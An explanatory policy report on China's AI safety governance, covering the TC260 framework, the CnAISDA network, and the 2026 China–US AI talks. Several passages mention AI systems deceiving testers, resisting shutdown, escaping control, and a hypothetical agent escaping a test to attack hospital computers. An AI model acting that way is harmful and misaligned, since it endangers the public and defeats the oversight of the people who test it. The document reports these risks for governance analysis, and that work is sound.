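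TC260 and Shanghai AI Lab grade risks in partly similar ways. TC260 considers where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The first two factors correspond roughly to the lab's factors of environment and capability. The third differs, since the principles in version 3.0 use scale and the lab uses the source of the threat. Scale works well for a popular chatbot, whose mistakes affect many people, but it could lead regulators to underrate the risk from a specialised biology model with a few dangerous users.

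Concordia AI published its brief on version 3.0 of the framework, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump", on 23 September 2026 and credits it to Gabriel Wagner, not Fang. Official thinking on frontier risks may still be unsettled. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, discussing version 2.0, thought that Beijing had moved frontier risks much higher on its agenda without deciding what to do about them.

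### Legal force

Companies must follow Chinese regulations, which officials can enforce with penalties, and mandatory national standards. A recommended standard generally binds them only when a law, regulation or contract requires it. TC260's framework ranks below all of these. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that ignores it may therefore have a harder time with the officials who oversee its products.

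Officials already talk about checking compliance. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new version's priorities, Li Yangchun of a state internet research institute described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a centre under the internet regulator, admitted that important tests were still missing, including those for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards.

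TC260 can give its framework more force by turning parts of it into standards. Concordia AI reported in its first newsletter of 2025 that the committee had drafted a plan covering 24 current and future standards, including new ones on loss of control, alignment and agents. One proposed guide would tell developers how to build safeguards against loss of control, but Concordia could not find out whether anyone was writing it. A separate committee under the industry ministry planned to finish its own AI standards within two to three years.

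Progress on frontier risks has been slower than the plans implied. TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies in September 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. Concordia also found that the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers. It interpreted the revision as a sign of a preference for adding AI to existing laws over passing a separate AI law.

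### Political content

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, objects that "safety" in Chinese standards includes political control of what AI systems produce. The texts support this. In version 1.0, TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI-generated content, and in version 3.0 it still warns about models that produce illegal information. Sheehan and Singer called the Communist Party's focus on "information content" unwavering. The regulator that guided the work on version 3.0 also oversees online censorship.

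The objection applies to the companies' commitments because a safety team may spend its time blocking either instructions for nerve agents or criticism of the Party, and the same filters can block both. A larger safety team or a model that is harder to jailbreak therefore does not prove that a company is working on frontier risks.

Chinese institutions now distinguish frontier risks from political speech. TC260 discusses shutdown resistance, deception of testers and autonomous cyberattacks under their own headings. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia concluded in its 2026 report that concern in China had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do.

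The reply is convincing on what worries Chinese experts, but less so on what companies must do. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI is binding and requires services to uphold "core socialist values", while the provisions on deception and shutdown resistance are in a voluntary framework. A company with limited staff therefore has a strong reason to deal with political content first.

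## China's AI safety association and cooperation with other countries

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which reissued the companies' commitments in 2025, is the body China presents abroad as its AI safety institute. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the event.

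The most detailed account of the association's origins is Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews. It traces the idea to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their own institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. By late 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the Chinese equivalent. Because the association is a network of existing institutions, the government did not have to choose between these groups.

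The association's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, which Singer and colleagues think may be meant to suit foreign readers. "Network" is also a more accurate description than "Association". The English version of the text CnAISDA presented in Paris called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version called for early warnings about such systems but did not mention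 thresholds. A threshold is more demanding because someone has to decide in advance what would trigger the warning.

The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests advanced models itself. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no staff, budget or testing programme of its own. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test models, but they were already doing so before CnAISDA existed.

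Concordia AI and the Carnegie researchers agree on most of these facts but emphasise different things. Concordia wrote about CnAISDA after the association organised the safety plenary at WAIC in July 2025. It highlighted a speech by Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, who said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues also noted the confirmation in their AI Frontiers commentary, but concluded that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action on global risks.

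Concordia mainly reported who spoke and what they said, while the Carnegie researchers asked what CnAISDA could do, which is the more useful question for judging whether it makes AI safer. The Carnegie researchers are not complete outsiders, however, since Carnegie co-hosted the 2025 workshop on crisis coordination with Concordia and the Tsinghua institute that helped launch CnAISDA. There is little record of CnAISDA's activity beyond the plenary, the reissued commitments and some panels with foreign experts, and there is no known joint testing with a foreign institute.

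### Concordia's case for cooperation

No statement by Fang on CnAISDA or international cooperation has been found. Brian Tse signed the "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025 at the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. Other signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The signers warned that advanced AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. They called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour, and more research into systems that are safe by design.

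Concordia's other projects follow the same approach, and none of them requires countries to stop competing. Its framework with Shanghai AI Lab offers developers a common way to set limits on risk, and the 2025 workshop dealt with preparing for emergencies.

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which mostly summarises the views of Chinese scholars, gives the fullest argument for why rivals would cooperate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that the most pressing risks cross borders. AI could help terrorists or criminals carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's systems to be safe. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and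 proposes narrower steps: exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, a shared vocabulary for risks, and a way to communicate about incidents.

Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers to join a 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would also need to agree on red lines for its use.

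Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that if China and the United States each try to become safer by getting ahead in AI, both may end up less safe. But Cai attaches two conditions to cooperation. China would not accept rules for assessing risk written by the United States alone, and neither country should use security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. The second condition would be difficult for the United States to meet, since it put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

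Concordia AI pointed out that these views are not official policy. Everyone it chose to summarise favoured talks, so the brief shows that influential Chinese scholars support cooperation but not how many of their colleagues disagree.

Concordia credited the first official AI dialogue between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, with producing the agreement on nuclear weapons later that year, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the talks had failed to achieve meaningful progress. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The nuclear agreement was a real result, but it was a statement of principle and did not settle the issues the delegations had come to discuss.

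Talks between experts outside government have been steadier. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). Such meetings continue when governments are not speaking, but the participants cannot commit their countries to anything.

### The China–US talks of 2026

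After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and might begin within four to eight weeks. Concordia AI welcomed the end of a two-year freeze in official talks but warned that China had not confirmed the timetable and that the agenda and participants were unclear.

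Its caution was justified, because the talks took about four months to begin. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mechanism's advantage is that senior officials already meet through it regularly, but using it also makes it easier for either side to use safety as leverage in disputes over tariffs or computer chips.

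President Xi made a state visit to the United States later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round of talks in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

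On 10 November Bessent said that the talks would continue around a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place.

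The agenda is close to what Xiao proposed in May, when she called for exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents. Both governments found this narrow form of cooperation realistic enough to adopt, at least on paper. The similarity doesn't prove that Chinese scholars influenced the agenda, since American officials had their own reasons to want both measures.

Making the channel work will be harder. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company escapes from a test and starts attacking hospital computers in the United States. The company would have to notice and tell the Chinese authorities. The authorities would have to decide the incident was serious enough to report, even though reporting it would expose a failure at a Chinese company. American officials would then have to believe that the attack was an accident. The public agreement provides for a channel but doesn't specify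 how these other steps would work.

### Doubts about influence and good faith

People often question whether the Chinese experts who promote safety have much power over policy. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remains the government's priority. But they also point out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo in April, warned at WAIC in July that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.

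This is good evidence that China's leaders are concerned about frontier risks, but there is less evidence that their concern has changed what they require of companies. Even TC260's later guidelines on AI emergencies did not explicitly cover those risks. At WAIC 2025, the organisers released an action plan that included sharing testing platforms and information about threats, but Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out.

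Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also doubts China's intentions, predicting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in ChinaTalk that earlier talks had turned into airings of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues.

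Xiao's proposals partly answer this objection, because they too are narrow and need little goodwill. A country can learn from another's testing methods without trusting its motives. The disagreement is over pressure on China. McGuire believes export controls would change Beijing's calculations, but the Chinese delegation in Geneva was preoccupied with getting them lifted. More pressure could therefore make China more eager to negotiate but less willing to discuss anything except the controls.

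The United States and China are also building rival groups of partners. In November 2026, the United States and nine allies signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China. In Shanghai, China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at WAIC in 2025. In an analysis of US-China relations, Tsinghua CISS wrote that some in Washington saw the new organisation as a response to an American-led initiative. It concluded that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, but that mistrust between them is also growing.

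China's cooperation with other countries on AI often focuses more on access than on dangers. At WAIC 2025, Chinese ministers met representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Concordia AI found that the official summary emphasised closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and that safety was on the agenda but not prominent. Poorer countries have good reasons for this emphasis, but it means a large international meeting in China does not necessarily indicate progress on frontier risks.

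### The visit to OpenAI and the dispute over slowing down

In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to explain China's approach to AI safety to technical staff and other employees. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, names Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng but does not mention Fang. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

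Tse and Ng said the conversations covered Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible international effort to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Maxwell does not report how Concordia answered.

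Both governments had rejected a slowdown the month before. When leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, Trump responded by describing a "conspiracy" against AI and writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). China's foreign ministry said that American warnings about rapid development would only disrupt global governance, according to *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, BriefTea's summary of a Guardian report. The research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

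Chinese experts repeated the rejection at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI, said "Development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao had previously written in Party newspapers that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. So the evidence Concordia has collected for years that Chinese experts worry about extreme risks does not show that they would support slowing down. The experts still wanted global cooperation and safety measures alongside continued innovation, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

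None of these statements answers the question Ng heard from American researchers, which was whether China would slow down if the United States did too. The US government has made no such offer, and the Chinese government has little reason to agree in advance, especially if it suspects that the proposal is meant to keep China behind.

Concordia's own proposals are partly connected to this dispute. Governments can share testing methods and report incidents while developing AI as fast as they like, but a developer whose model crosses a red line is supposed to stop. A country that accepted such a rule would be agreeing to slow down in specific circumstances.

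That may still be easier to accept than a general slowdown. Gao argued that regulation should focus on making AI systems trustworthy, which leaves room to stop a particular system that fails its tests. But a developer that stops at a red line could fall behind a foreign competitor that secretly continues, which is why the Shanghai Consensus called for red lines that others can verify. The China–US agreements announced so far include no way to verify them.
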